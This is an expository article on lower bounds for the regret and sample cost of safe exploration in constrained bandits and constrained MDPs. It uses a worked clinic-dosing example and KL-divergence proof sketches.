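# Lower bounds on the cost of safety during learning: how much regret and how many samples safe exploration must take

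## What does it mean to learn safely, and what does a lower bound on its cost say?

Safe exploration is learning by trial and error while avoiding actions that do too much harm, without knowing in advance which actions those are. The learner is an algorithm that repeatedly acts and observes what happens. It can often find out whether an action is harmful only by trying it, so it has to be cautious. As a result, it gives up reward it could have had, or it needs more observations before it can settle on a good way of acting. A lower bound on the cost of safety is a theorem that every possible algorithm must lose at least a certain amount of reward, or use at least a certain number of extra observations, to learn safely.

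### A clinic with three doses

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. A learner has K actions (the arms) and T rounds. In each round it pulls one arm and observes only that arm's reward, which is random with an unknown average. In the constrained version, each pull also produces a random cost, and the average cost must not exceed a known threshold. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives the example of a drug that relieves a symptom but must not have too many side effects.

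Suppose each round treats one patient and each arm is a dose. The reward is 1 if the symptom clears, the cost is 1 if the patient gets a headache, and the clinic wants the chance of a headache to be at most 1/2. That limit is lax for a real drug, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.

| Dose | Average reward | Average cost | Slack below 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Standard | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
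| High | 0.9 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

The learner does not have this table. It knows the threshold and that the standard dose, in use for years, causes headaches in at most 45% of patients. In the plain bandit model, results on one arm carry no information about another, so the learner cannot infer that the low dose is milder still, as a doctor would guess.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, here a probability for each dose. It is feasible if its expected cost is at or below the threshold. Giving everyone the high dose is infeasible. Giving it with probability 2/3, and the low dose otherwise, has expected cost 2/3 × 0.60 + 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.50, exactly the threshold, and expected reward 0.667. No feasible policy has a higher expected reward. The best policy therefore randomises between two arms, whereas in an ordinary bandit randomising is never optimal unless arms tie. Genalti, Stradi and colleagues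 (2025), in *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs*, give this as the reason for comparing learners against randomised strategies.

Regret is the reward the learner loses compared with the best feasible policy, summed over all rounds. A clinic that gives 1,000 patients the standard dose has a regret of 1,000 × (0.667 − 0.4), or about 267. Regret excludes the drop from 0.9 to 0.667, because the constraint imposes that loss even on a learner who knows the full table. Regret can be negative if the learner violates the constraint. A clinic that gives all 1,000 patients the high dose does so and has a regret of about −233, so a regret figure means little unless one knows whether the learner kept the constraint.

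Some papers minimise losses instead of maximising rewards, which changes only the sign. In a more substantial variation, an adversary chooses the losses each round while the costs stay random. Genalti and colleagues keep the costs random because Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that no algorithm can keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than T if an adversary controls both the losses and the costs.

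### From one decision to many

Most treatments last longer than one visit. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the learner sees a state, such as the patient's condition this week, and picks an action. It then receives a reward and a cost, and the state changes with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. An episode is one course of treatment and has a fixed number of steps, H. A policy now gives a probability for every action in every state at every step, and the constraint applies to the expected total cost over the episode. A discounted problem has no fixed end. Instead, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so roughly the next 1/(1−γ) steps matter.

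A bandit is a CMDP with one state and one step, so a lower bound for bandits also holds for the worst case over CMDPs. Zuo and Stradi (2026) use this in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, where they prove their lower bound for CMDPs on problems with one step, three actions and a threshold of 1/2.

### What has to be safe

"The learner is safe" can mean several things, and the theorems differ accordingly.

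- **The expected cost of the policy is safe in each round.** The lottery between the high and the low dose passes. In a CMDP the unit is the episode, so a costly step may be balanced by a cheap one. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, have in mind a drone that may draw a lot of power for a while but must not drain its battery.
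- **Every single action is safe.** Each dose the clinic gives must itself have an average cost of at most 1/2. The lottery fails, because one of its two doses has a cost of 0.60, and the best the clinic can do is the standard dose, with reward 0.4.
- **Only the total is safe.** The clinic may give 600 patients the high dose and the next 400 the low one. It expects 480 headaches where the threshold would allow 500.

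All of these concern averages, so even a clinic that meets the requirement on every action and gives only the standard dose will cause headaches in 45% of its patients.

Requiring safety in every round, rather than only in total, rules out a long unsafe stretch that is offset by safer rounds later. The distinction can still look artificial, because a clinic that chooses each patient's dose by coin toss and one that follows a schedule may give the same doses in the same proportions, yet only the first has a safe policy in every round.

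Violation is the sum, over all rounds, of the amount by which the policy's expected cost exceeds the threshold, with rounds that have no excess counted as zero. The 600/400 schedule has a violation of 600 × 0.10 = 60. If safe rounds could offset unsafe ones, the sum would be 60 − 400 × 0.20 = −20, and the schedule would appear to have no violation. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) uses "weak" for measures that allow this cancelling and "strong" for those that do not. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that algorithms with only a weak guarantee can have a safe policy on average and still be unsafe in half of all episodes. From here on, "violation" means strong violation unless labelled otherwise.

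The same idea applies to constraints on actions within an episode. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, add up the amount by which each step exceeds the limit, so a step under the limit cannot offset one over it.

A separate choice is how strictly the learner must keep the constraint while it learns. A hard constraint must hold in every round, except with a small probability δ. This exception is needed because the learner relies on random data, which may be unrepresentative. A soft constraint may be broken, provided that total violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If total violation grows like √T, for example, it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds and about 1,000 after a million. Each round that exceeds the threshold by 0.05 or more adds at least 0.05 to the total, so there can be at most about 2,000 such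 rounds in the first 10,000 and 20,000 in the first million. Their maximum share falls from 20% to 2%, although their number may keep rising.

To satisfy a hard constraint from the first round, a learner needs some knowledge at the start. Usually this is a baseline, which is a policy or action that the learner already knows to be safe, such as the standard dose.

### Two margins, ρ and d

Two numbers describe how much room a constraint leaves. In the notation of Zuo and Stradi, with thresholds αᵢ for constraints i = 1, …, m, and known upper limits βᵢ on the baseline's expected costs, they are

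d = minᵢ (αᵢ − βᵢ)

ρ = max over policies π of minᵢ (αᵢ − costᵢ(π)).

The baseline margin d is the slack of the policy the learner starts with. The Slater margin ρ is the largest slack that any policy has on all constraints at once. Since the baseline is a policy, d is at most ρ. The learner knows d but, in general, not ρ.

In the clinic, d = 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05. The low dose has the lowest cost, so ρ = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. The problem therefore has a fair amount of room, but at the start the clinic can prove only a quarter of it.

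With one constraint in a bandit, ρ is the slack of the arm with the lowest cost. With several constraints, ρ can depend on a mixture of arms. Suppose one arm has costs 0.2 and 0.6 on two constraints, the other has 0.6 and 0.2, and both thresholds are 0.5. Neither arm is feasible alone, but choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected cost of 0.4 on each constraint, so ρ = 0.1. In a CMDP with H steps, the costs add up and the margins can be as large as H, so comparing them with margins from a bandit requires dividing them by H first.

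The margins matter because they limit mixing, the standard way to try something uncertain under a hard constraint on expected cost. The learner plays the untested policy with probability q and the baseline otherwise. If it knows only that the cost of a new dose cannot exceed 1, then 0.45(1 − q) + q cannot exceed 0.50, so q is at most 1/11. If it started from the low dose, with a slack of 0.20, it could use q = 2/7, about three times as much. Several of the lower bounds rest on how little a learner can find out at such rates, which is why regret depends on the two margins.

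### What the bounds claim

An upper bound shows that a particular algorithm's regret is at most a given amount on every problem in a class. A minimax lower bound shows that every algorithm has at least a given amount of regret on at least one problem in the class. That problem may be different for each algorithm, and the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out that the algorithm may still do well on most of the others. When the two bounds agree, we know how difficult the class as a whole is.

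When upper and lower bounds agree, they nearly always do so only up to constant factors. O(f) means "at most a constant times f" once the quantities involved are large enough, Ω(f) means "at least a constant times f", and Θ(f) means both. A tilde, as in Õ(f), means that logarithmic factors are ignored too. A quantity is o(T) if it grows more slowly than T.

An instance-dependent bound uses features of the particular problem instead of the worst case. In an ordinary bandit, the main feature is the gap Δ between the best arm's average reward and another arm's. Standard algorithms have regret of order (log T)/Δ, summed over the inferior arms. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, (log T)/Δ is about 138, while the worst-case rate √(KT) is about 1,414 (both before constants). The matching lower bound covers only algorithms that do reasonably well on every problem, because an algorithm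 that always plays the first arm has no regret on problems where that arm is best.

### Two problems that look alike

Nearly all the lower bounds in this subject come from one method. It uses two problems that require different behaviour but produce data so similar that the learner cannot tell which problem it is in. The learner will therefore behave in much the same way in both, which is a mistake in one of them. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) says that its authors were not aware of any other technique for bandit lower bounds.

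"Similar" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over outcomes x,

KL(P, Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

This is the average strength of evidence, per observation, in favour of P over Q when P is true. It is zero only if the two are identical. The method relies on two of its properties. The chain rule: for independent observations the divergences add up, so n observations carry n times the divergence of one. And Pinsker's inequality: for any event E,

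2(P(E) − Q(E))² ≤ KL(P, Q).

If the divergence is small, no event can be much more likely under P than under Q, including any decision the learner bases on the data.

Now take a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/2 or 1/2 + ε. How many tosses does it take to find out which?

1. For one toss the divergence is (1/2 + ε) ln(1 + 2ε) + (1/2 − ε) ln(1 − 2ε), which is very nearly 2ε² when ε is small.
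2. By the chain rule, n tosses have a divergence of about 2nε².
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of announcing "biased" can differ between the two coins by at most about √(2nε²/2) = ε√n.
4. A test that is right 99% of the time on either coin announces "biased" with probability at least 0.99 for one and at most 0.01 for the other. So ε√n must be at least 0.98, and n at least about 0.96/ε².

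For ε = 0.01 this gives roughly 9,600 tosses, and halving ε quadruples the number. The argument doesn't depend on how the test works, so it applies to every test.

The lower bound has the correct dependence on ε, but its constant is too low by a factor of between five and six. The obvious test checks whether the share of heads is above or below the halfway point, 50.5%. After 10,000 tosses the standard error is half a percentage point, so this test is still wrong about one time in six. It needs about 54,000 tosses to be right 99% of the time. Such looseness is normal, and the numerical constants in later theorems are best read with it in mind.

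Unlike a test, a learner chooses what to observe, but the chain rule still holds in the form that Zuo and Stradi use. The total divergence is the sum, over actions, of the expected number of times the learner takes the action multiplied by the divergence between that action's two distributions. Actions with the same distribution in both problems add nothing to the sum, so a learner that avoids the only informative action can't tell the problems apart, however long it runs.

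Suppose the clinic's high dose causes headaches in either 50% or 51% of patients. The clinic may give it to everybody if the rate is 50%, but not if it is 51%. Telling the two rates apart is the same problem as the coin above with ε = 0.01, so it takes on the order of 10,000 patients *on the high dose*. Under a hard constraint, the clinic must meanwhile treat its patients as if the rate were 51%.

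### The price without any constraint

To measure how much regret safety constraints add, one needs to know the regret of learning without them. For the bandit, the two-problem method gives a lower bound. In the first problem, all K arms have average reward 1/2. Over T rounds (with T at least K), the learner pulls some arm at most T/K times on average. The second problem raises only that arm's average reward, to 1/2 + ε. Only pulls of this arm help distinguish the two problems, so the total divergence is about 2ε²T/K, and by Pinsker's inequality no event's probability differs between them by more than about ε√(T/K). With ε = ¼√(K/T), this bound is 1/4. In the second problem, the learner therefore pulls the better arm at most T/K + T/4 times on average, which is no more than three quarters of all rounds. It loses ε in each remaining round, so its regret is at least about √(KT)/16.

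The raised arm is whichever one the learner neglects, which is why the result is stated as "for every algorithm there is a problem." *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) gives 1/20 of the smaller of √(KT) and T as a lower bound on any strategy's worst-case regret. For three doses and 10,000 patients, √(KT) is about 173, so for every algorithm there is a problem on which it gives up at least 8.6 recoveries on average. Simple algorithms come within a logarithmic factor of √(KT), and the textbook credits Audibert and Bubeck (2010) with removing the logarithm. The best achievable worst-case regret without a safety constraint is therefore Θ(√(KT)).

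The other measure is sample complexity, the number of observations a learner needs to return a policy within ε of the best. Reward earned during learning does not count. The learner usually has a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. With a constraint, the returned policy is compared with the best feasible policy. One must also specify whether the returned policy has to satisfy the constraint exactly (strict feasibility) or may violate it by a small amount (relaxed feasibility).

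For an unconstrained discounted problem with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the number is of order

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, arrived at this rate for estimating the value of each action, a slightly different task from returning a good policy. The most basic method estimates the transition probabilities from samples, then solves the estimated problem as if it were the true one. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, prove that this method reaches the rate, with a factor log(SA/δ), for every meaningful ε. They also prove a matching lower bound for learners that fix in advance how often to sample each state and action, after finding gaps in the proof of a lower bound that Azar and colleagues published in 2013. For learners that adapt their sampling as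 they go, the best lower bound Zurek and Chen list has log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ).

With ten patient conditions, three doses, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 30 × 1,000 × 100, or 3 million samples. Moving γ to 0.99 multiplies this by a thousand, partly because values can now reach 100 instead of 10, which makes an error of 0.1 ten times smaller relative to the maximum value. If ε grows in proportion, to 1, the count rises only tenfold, to 30 million. The guarantee that Zurek and Chen prove again has a large constant, multiplying the formula by 37², or 1,369, and by the logarithm.

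These two rates, √(KT) for regret and SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) for samples, are the baseline for measuring the cost of safety. A constrained learner is compared only with the best feasible policy, so the cost doesn't include reward that the constraint puts out of reach. The cost of safety is the regret or samples required beyond these rates because the learner did not know at the start where the limit lay.

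## Can a learner avoid every violation without knowing a safe action at the start?

In general it cannot, because if a learner knows nothing about its actions, there is a problem on which its first choice is likely to break the constraint.

### The first choice

Suppose exactly one of K actions is safe, the learner does not know which, and every action it takes must be safe.

1. The learner has no data yet. Its rule for the first action is therefore a fixed list of probabilities p₁, …, p_K, the same on every problem.
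2. The learner has to act, so the probabilities add up to 1, and at least one of them, pⱼ, is no larger than 1/K.
3. Any of the actions could be the safe one. On the problem where action j is, the first action is unsafe with probability 1 − pⱼ, which is at least 1 − 1/K.

This probability is 0.9 with ten actions and 0.5 with two, which is still far above any failure probability δ that a hard constraint would normally allow. The first step of the argument fails if the learner has earlier data, the second if it may wait or ask for help, and the third if it has a baseline.

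The learner can keep making unsafe trials after the first, even if a single trial reveals whether an action is safe. Suppose exactly one of K actions is safe, and it is chosen at random. On average, it sits in the middle of whatever order the learner tries them, so the learner makes (K − 1)/2 unsafe trials on average, or 4.5 with ten actions. There is therefore at least one problem on which the learner averages at least that many.

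When the constraint applies to a policy's expected cost, a learner can sometimes avoid violations by choosing at random, even without knowing which action is safe. Suppose one of two doses never causes headaches and the other always does, but the clinic doesn't know which is which. A coin toss between them has an expected cost of 1/2, so the clinic can respect its limit of 1/2 from the first patient. This becomes harder with more unsafe actions. If there are K actions, and the safe one has slack s while each of the others exceeds the threshold by g, then every first policy is infeasible on some problem once (K − 1)g > s. With the two doses, g and s are both 0.5, so the coin toss just meets the limit. Adding a third dose that always causes headaches raises (K − 1)g to 1, and no first policy is then feasible on every problem.

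### A safe set that cannot grow

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, therefore give the learner a set of safe actions at the start, but prove that this may not be enough. In their setting, the learner knows a class F of candidate constraint functions that contains the true one, f\*. An action a is safe if f\*(a) ≤ 0. After playing a, the learner observes f\*(a) plus random noise.

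Let P be a set of actions that includes all those the learner knows to be safe, and suppose that

- every action in P is safe;
- for every action a outside P, the class F contains a function that agrees with f\* on all of P but makes a unsafe;
- the best action in P is worse than the best safe action overall by at least c > 0 per round.

Then any learner that keeps the constraint in every round with high probability has a regret of at least cT.

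For the proof, take an action a outside P and the function f that the second condition supplies. As long as the learner has played only actions in P, its observations have the same distribution under f as under f\*, so the KL divergence between the two problems is zero. The learner is then exactly as likely to make a its first step outside P in one problem as in the other. If f is the truth, that step is a violation, so its probability is at most δ. With m actions outside P, the learner leaves P with probability at most mδ. Otherwise it loses at least c in every round. (Sridharan and Yoo treat "with high probability" as near-certainty and do not track the factor m.)

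More rounds would not help because the divergence stays at zero, and knowing the rewards would not help either, because the proof does not rely on the learner not knowing them.

Suppose the clinic must never give an unsafe dose, and that there is a fourth dose with reward 0.7 and cost 0.40. That dose is safe, but the clinic doesn't know it, and in the plain bandit model it can't find out by giving the standard dose, however many patients it treats. The clinic therefore stays at a reward of 0.4 and loses 0.3 recoveries per patient, which adds up to 300 over 1,000 patients and 3,000 over 10,000.

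If only the expected cost of each round has to be safe, the clinic can try the new dose by giving it with probability 1/11, as before. If the standard dose's cost were exactly 0.50, leaving no slack (d = 0), the clinic could not risk the new dose at any probability. With any positive d it can, but learning takes longer as d shrinks.

Structure that links the actions can also help, and Sridharan and Yoo analyze this for linear constraints. Here an action is a point a in n-dimensional space, and it is safe if f·a ≤ b for an unknown vector f. If b = 0 and the learner knows only that the origin is safe, it can never leave the origin, because every observation there is pure noise. If b is positive and the learner knows that every point within distance b of the origin is safe, it can learn about f by choosing actions on the edge of that ball.

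In one dimension, let b = 0.1 and f = 0.2, so that actions up to 0.5 are safe. At first the learner knows only that f is at most 1, which allows actions up to 0.1. After it plays 0.1 for 10,000 rounds, with noise of standard deviation 1, the standard error of its estimate of f is 0.1. If the estimate is exactly right, the learner can be fairly confident that f is below 0.4, and can play actions up to 0.25. Each observation at 0.25 gives 6.25 times as much information about f as one at 0.1, so the learner can expand its range of actions again sooner.

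Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm keeps two sets of actions, those that may be safe and those that are safe with probability at least 1 − δ. It picks a good action from the first set and scales it towards the origin until it lies in the second. For linear losses that the learner observes in full, they prove a regret bound of order (n/b)√T, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier algorithm they know of had a bound of order T^(2/3).

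They also prove a broader limit. In each round, a learner that stays among certified actions gives up some reward and gains some information about the constraint. No safe learner can have regret o(T) if, whatever actions it chooses, the reward it gives up exceeds a fixed multiple of the information it gains by an amount that does not average out to zero. This result is asymptotic, so it gives no figure for a finite number of rounds.

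### How much violation a learner has to accept

A learner without a known safe action will violate the constraint, but it can limit by how much. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, study this in a CMDP where each state has a cost and is unsafe if that cost exceeds the threshold. The learner sees a noisy version of the cost when it visits a state. Total violation is the sum of the excess cost over every step, and T counts steps, not episodes. They don't assume a known safe action, only that some policy never reaches an unsafe state.

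A harmless state can still be a bad place to be, like a road that ends at a cliff. Their algorithm, SUCBVI, therefore works backwards from the last step and marks a state as dangerous if every action there has some chance of leading to a dangerous state. It starts out treating everything as safe and corrects itself as observations come in. With high probability its violation is at most of order

√(ST) + S²AH²,

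up to logarithms, and its regret grows like √(SAT) times a power of H.

The first term comes from states whose danger the learner is slow to recognise. If a state still looks safe after n visits, its excess is at most about 1/√n. Summing this over visits and then over states gives √(ST). The second term comes from actions that lead somewhere they have never led before. There are at most S²AH such transitions, one for each combination of step, state, action and next state, and each disrupts at most one episode of H steps.

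If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least C, the learner recognises each one sooner, and the bound becomes S/C + S²AH². Apart from logarithms, this doesn't grow with T. For 13 states, three actions and nine steps, S²AH² is about 41,000, while √(ST) reaches 3,400 after 900,000 steps. Ignoring constants, the surprises account for most of the guarantee for the first 130 million steps.

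Xiong and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, but only for learners whose expected regret is at most T/24 on every problem. Any such learner has an expected violation of order √(ST) or more on some problem. In their hard problems, the learner walks down a tree to one of several leaves and stays there for the last two thirds of the episode. Leaf 1 gives no reward and has a cost of exactly 1/2, the threshold. All other leaves give a reward of 1 per step. In problem 1, these other leaves all have cost 1/2 + Δ, so only leaf 1 is safe. In problem i, leaf i also has cost 1/2, and the best safe policy goes there.

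With the same 13 states, nine of them leaves, and 100,000 episodes of nine steps, the learner spends 600,000 of its 900,000 steps on leaves.

1. In problem 1, let i be the leaf the learner visits least, leaving leaf 1 aside. The learner goes there in at most an eighth of the episodes, so it makes at most 75,000 observations of that leaf's cost on average.
2. Each of these has a divergence of Δ²/2 between problems 1 and i, for which Xiong and colleagues use the generous bound 4Δ². With Δ = 0.0018, the total divergence is at most 1.
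3. By an inequality of Bretagnolle and Huber, the probability of an event in one problem plus the probability of its opposite in the other is at least ½e^(−KL), here 0.18. Apply this to the event that the learner goes to leaf 1 in at most half of the episodes.
4. In problem i, going to leaf 1 more often than that means a regret of at least 300,000. The expected regret is at most T/24 = 37,500, so the probability is at most 0.125.
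5. In problem 1, then, the learner spends half of its episodes or more on unsafe leaves with probability at least 0.059. The violation is then at least 300,000 × 0.0018, or about 550, which makes the expected violation at least 32.

Leaf 1 is safe in all of these problems, and the proof would not change if the learner knew this. A learner that always chose leaf 1 would have no violation, but it would have linear regret in problem i, because leaf 1 is exactly at the threshold and the learner can observe another leaf's cost only by visiting it. So a learner with low regret must incur the √(ST) violation when its safe option has no slack, whether or not it knows which option is safe.

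The lower bound matches the upper bound's dependence on S and T once T is large enough for the first term to dominate. It is also consistent with the gap-dependent bound, because Δ shrinks like √(S/T) as T grows, and substituting that gap into S/C gives √(ST). Xiong and colleagues give no lower bound for a fixed gap.

Their other lower bound concerns reward. In these problems, the state with clearly the highest reward is unsafe. A learner that ignores safety soon finds it, with regret of about T^((1−α)/2), where α is any chosen number between 0 and 1. A learner whose violation may grow only like T^(1−α) must avoid that state most of the time and compare leaves with nearly equal rewards. Its regret against the best safe policy is then of order √(HST) on at least one of the problems. With α = 1/2 and a million steps, regret grows from about 32 (T^(1/4)) to 1,000 (√T), ignoring the other factors.

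### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In the CMDP of Xiong and colleagues, the effects of a mistake end with the episode. Without that reset, one mistake can lower the reward permanently. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. This is the first-choice argument with K = 2. If the rewards are 1 and 0, any learner has an expected regret of at least T/2 on one of the two versions of the problem. Some definitions of regret compare the learner with the best it could do from the states it has actually reached, so they give a learner in Hell zero regret.

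Most exploration guarantees exclude such problems by assuming ergodicity, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that physical systems rarely satisfy this assumption. For example, a helicopter can't fly back after a crash. They instead make the ability to return a constraint on exploration. The learner has a belief, a probability distribution over possible environments. It may follow an exploration policy only if, under this belief, it could return to its home state with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.8, whenever somebody calls it back.

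The definition requires a single return policy that works well enough across the whole belief. Their counterexamples show that ruling out certain states or actions isn't enough, because the same action can be part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one, depending on how often the learner uses it. Nor is it enough to be certain that a way back exists. If the way home is equally likely to be left or right, and the wrong turn is fatal, the learner is in danger even though it knows there is a route.

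Planning with average probabilities can also mislead. Suppose a switch either always takes the learner home or never does, with equal probability. The switch works half the time on average, so a planner that uses this average calculates that repeated attempts will eventually succeed with probability 1, when the true probability is 1/2.

Deciding whether any policy meets the constraint is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel replace the constraint with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. They plan with the average probabilities but subtract a penalty wherever the belief is uncertain. For the switch, the penalty is 0.5 per attempt, which lowers the estimated chance of return from 1 to 0. This estimate is below the true chance of 1/2, so the learner stays safe but may reject acceptable exploration. Their method has no regret bound.

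### Asking for help

A mentor can tell the learner about an action before the learner tries it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that sees an input in each round and either acts or asks what the mentor would do. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. Regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all T rounds minus the learner's. The learner never observes payoffs, but it can generalise, because using the mentor's advice for one input on another lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

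Even so, if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret tends to 1. The proof divides the interval of possible inputs into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the safe one is chosen independently for each section. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, the learner asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there. It is wrong in about 450,000 rounds, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per wrong guess. Its chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would survive for certain.

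The number of sections must be between the number of questions and T. If there were as many sections as rounds, each would be so narrow that even a learner that is always wrong would survive with probability at least e^(−1/2), or about 61%.

The construction uses a mentor whose decisions can follow any pattern. If the mentor's policy instead belongs to a class that is learnable in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, an algorithm by Plaut, Zhu and Russell succeeds. It learns the policy by asking the mentor occasional questions at random times. It also asks before taking an action if the current input is too far from the earlier inputs for which the mentor recommended that action. Together, these questions keep mistakes few and small. For two actions and inputs in n dimensions, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic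 and other factors.

Over a million rounds, that is a regret of 1% and 100,000 questions in one dimension, and a regret of 52% and 720,000 questions in ten. The result shows that safe learning with a mentor is possible in principle, but a learner with ten-dimensional inputs would ask the mentor about most of its inputs.

The 2025 paper extends this to environments with irreversible transitions, infinitely many states and no resets. Plaut and colleagues compare the learner with a mentor who starts from the same state and follows their own path, so regret includes the full loss from falling into Hell. Both the average regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor a question go to zero. The total regret grows roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in n dimensions, or T^(3/4) in one.

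Kosoy's 2019 work studies delegative reinforcement learning, in which the learner can hand a decision over to an adviser. It covers environments with finitely many states and a finite list of hypotheses about them. According to Plaut and colleagues, the adviser needn't be optimal. If it takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the learner's average regret still goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. The regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states, and the learner must keep updating the probability of every hypothesis.

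### What a learner has to know

Plaut and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that the CMDP algorithms that satisfy unknown constraints rely on a baseline with slack, regular resets and observed costs. Without observed costs, a learner could mix a new action into the baseline for years and never find out whether it is safe.

A learner that knows a bound on the baseline's cost can work out how much it may mix in other actions from the first round. A clinic that knew the standard dose was safe, but not by how much, could measure the slack by giving that dose to everyone. If the true cost were 0.45 and the slack 0.05, the clinic would need about 1,600 patients to bring two standard errors down to 0.025, and only then could it count on even half of the slack.

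Smoothness and linearity let a learner draw conclusions about actions it has not tried. They matter most when each action must be safe, because the learner then cannot rely on mixing actions. For a finite set of actions, Sridharan and Yoo instead assume directly that any two candidate constraints differ by a minimum amount on some action the learner already knows to be safe. The learner can then identify the true constraint before it tries any action outside the safe set.

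A learner that can ask a mentor for help doesn't need a baseline, but it still needs some other assumptions. Plaut and colleagues prove that if advice about one input doesn't carry over to others, a learner that rarely asks cannot avoid catastrophe, even when the mentor's policy is easy to learn in the ordinary sense. Their algorithm doesn't need to know L, but it must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's.

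## How does the Slater margin multiply regret?

A learner that must satisfy a constraint in every round has to keep its estimated cost below the threshold by about as much as the estimate might be wrong. This buffer reduces reward, and the Slater margin ρ bounds the loss. Suppose the learner follows a feasible policy but, with probability x/ρ, plays the policy with the largest slack instead. The mixture has a slack of at least x, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1, it gives up at most x/ρ per round. In the clinic, ρ is 0.20, so a buffer of 0.01 loses at most 0.05 recoveries per patient. The actual loss is 0.023, because the clinic only has to lower the share of the high dose from 66.7% to 63.3%.

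After t rounds, a learner can estimate an average cost to within about 1/√t, so it needs a safety buffer of about that size. Over T rounds, these buffers sum to about 2√T. Each unit of buffer can add up to 1/ρ of regret, so the total regret can reach order √T/ρ. Zuo and Stradi prove that every algorithm that keeps a hard constraint must incur at least this much regret on some problem, up to a constant factor.

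### Two problems that differ in one cost

Their theorem covers any algorithm that, on every problem with baseline margin d and Slater margin ρ, keeps the constraint in all T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that δ is at most 1/16, that d ≤ ρ ≤ 1/8, and that T is at least 1/(dρ). For each such algorithm there is a problem with one state, one step, one constraint and three actions on which, with probability at least 3/4 − 2δ, the regret is at least a constant times

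√T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

The second term is the price of starting from a baseline with little slack, and its proof uses a different pair of problems. The pair behind √T/ρ has a threshold of 1/2 and losses instead of rewards, with ε = 1/(8√T):

| Action | Loss | Average cost in problem A | Average cost in problem B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 − d | 1/2 − d |
| Zero-loss action | 0 | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 |
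| Safest action | 1/2 | 1/2 − ρ | 1/2 − ρ |

In problem B the learner could play the zero-loss action in every round, but in problem A that action slightly violates the constraint, so the learner has to mix in another one.

1. Let p be the probability that the learner gives to the baseline and the safest action together in some round. Neither has a slack above ρ, so in problem A the expected cost is at least (1 − p)(1/2 + ε) + p(1/2 − ρ) = 1/2 + ε − p(ε + ρ). This is at most 1/2 only if p is at least ε/(ε + ρ).
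2. The learner keeps the constraint in every round of problem A with probability at least 1 − δ. With at least that probability, the values of p over all rounds add up to Tε/(ε + ρ) or more.
3. Only plays of the zero-loss action help to tell the problems apart. Each has a divergence of at most 4ε² (about 2ε² in fact), and there are at most T of them, so the total is at most 4Tε² = 1/16.
4. By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability differs between the problems by more than √(1/32), or about 0.18, which Zuo and Stradi round up to 1/4. In problem B, therefore, the values of p also add up to Tε/(ε + ρ) or more, with probability at least 3/4 − δ.
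5. In problem B, every unit of p costs 1/2. The regret is then at least Tε/(2(ε + ρ)).

Since d ≤ ρ, the condition T ≥ 1/(dρ) implies that T ≥ 1/ρ² and ε ≤ ρ/8. Replacing ε + ρ with the larger 2ρ then gives the simpler bound √T/(32ρ).

In problem A the mixing causes no regret, because the best feasible policy also plays the safest action with probability ε/(ε + ρ). In problem B the mixing is unnecessary and causes regret, but a learner that stopped mixing there would very probably also stop in problem A, where stopping would break the constraint.

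Let T be 10,000 and ρ be 0.1. Then ε is 0.00125, and the learner must give the two costlier actions a probability of at least 0.00125/0.10125, or about 1.2%, in every round. That is about 123 rounds and a regret of about 62, compared with about 31 from the simplified bound. Regret in problem B can't be negative, so the expected regret is at least (3/4 − δ) × 62, or about 46 when δ is 1%.

The data help little here because, after 10,000 plays of the zero-loss action, the standard error of its estimated cost is 0.005, four times the difference the learner would need to detect.

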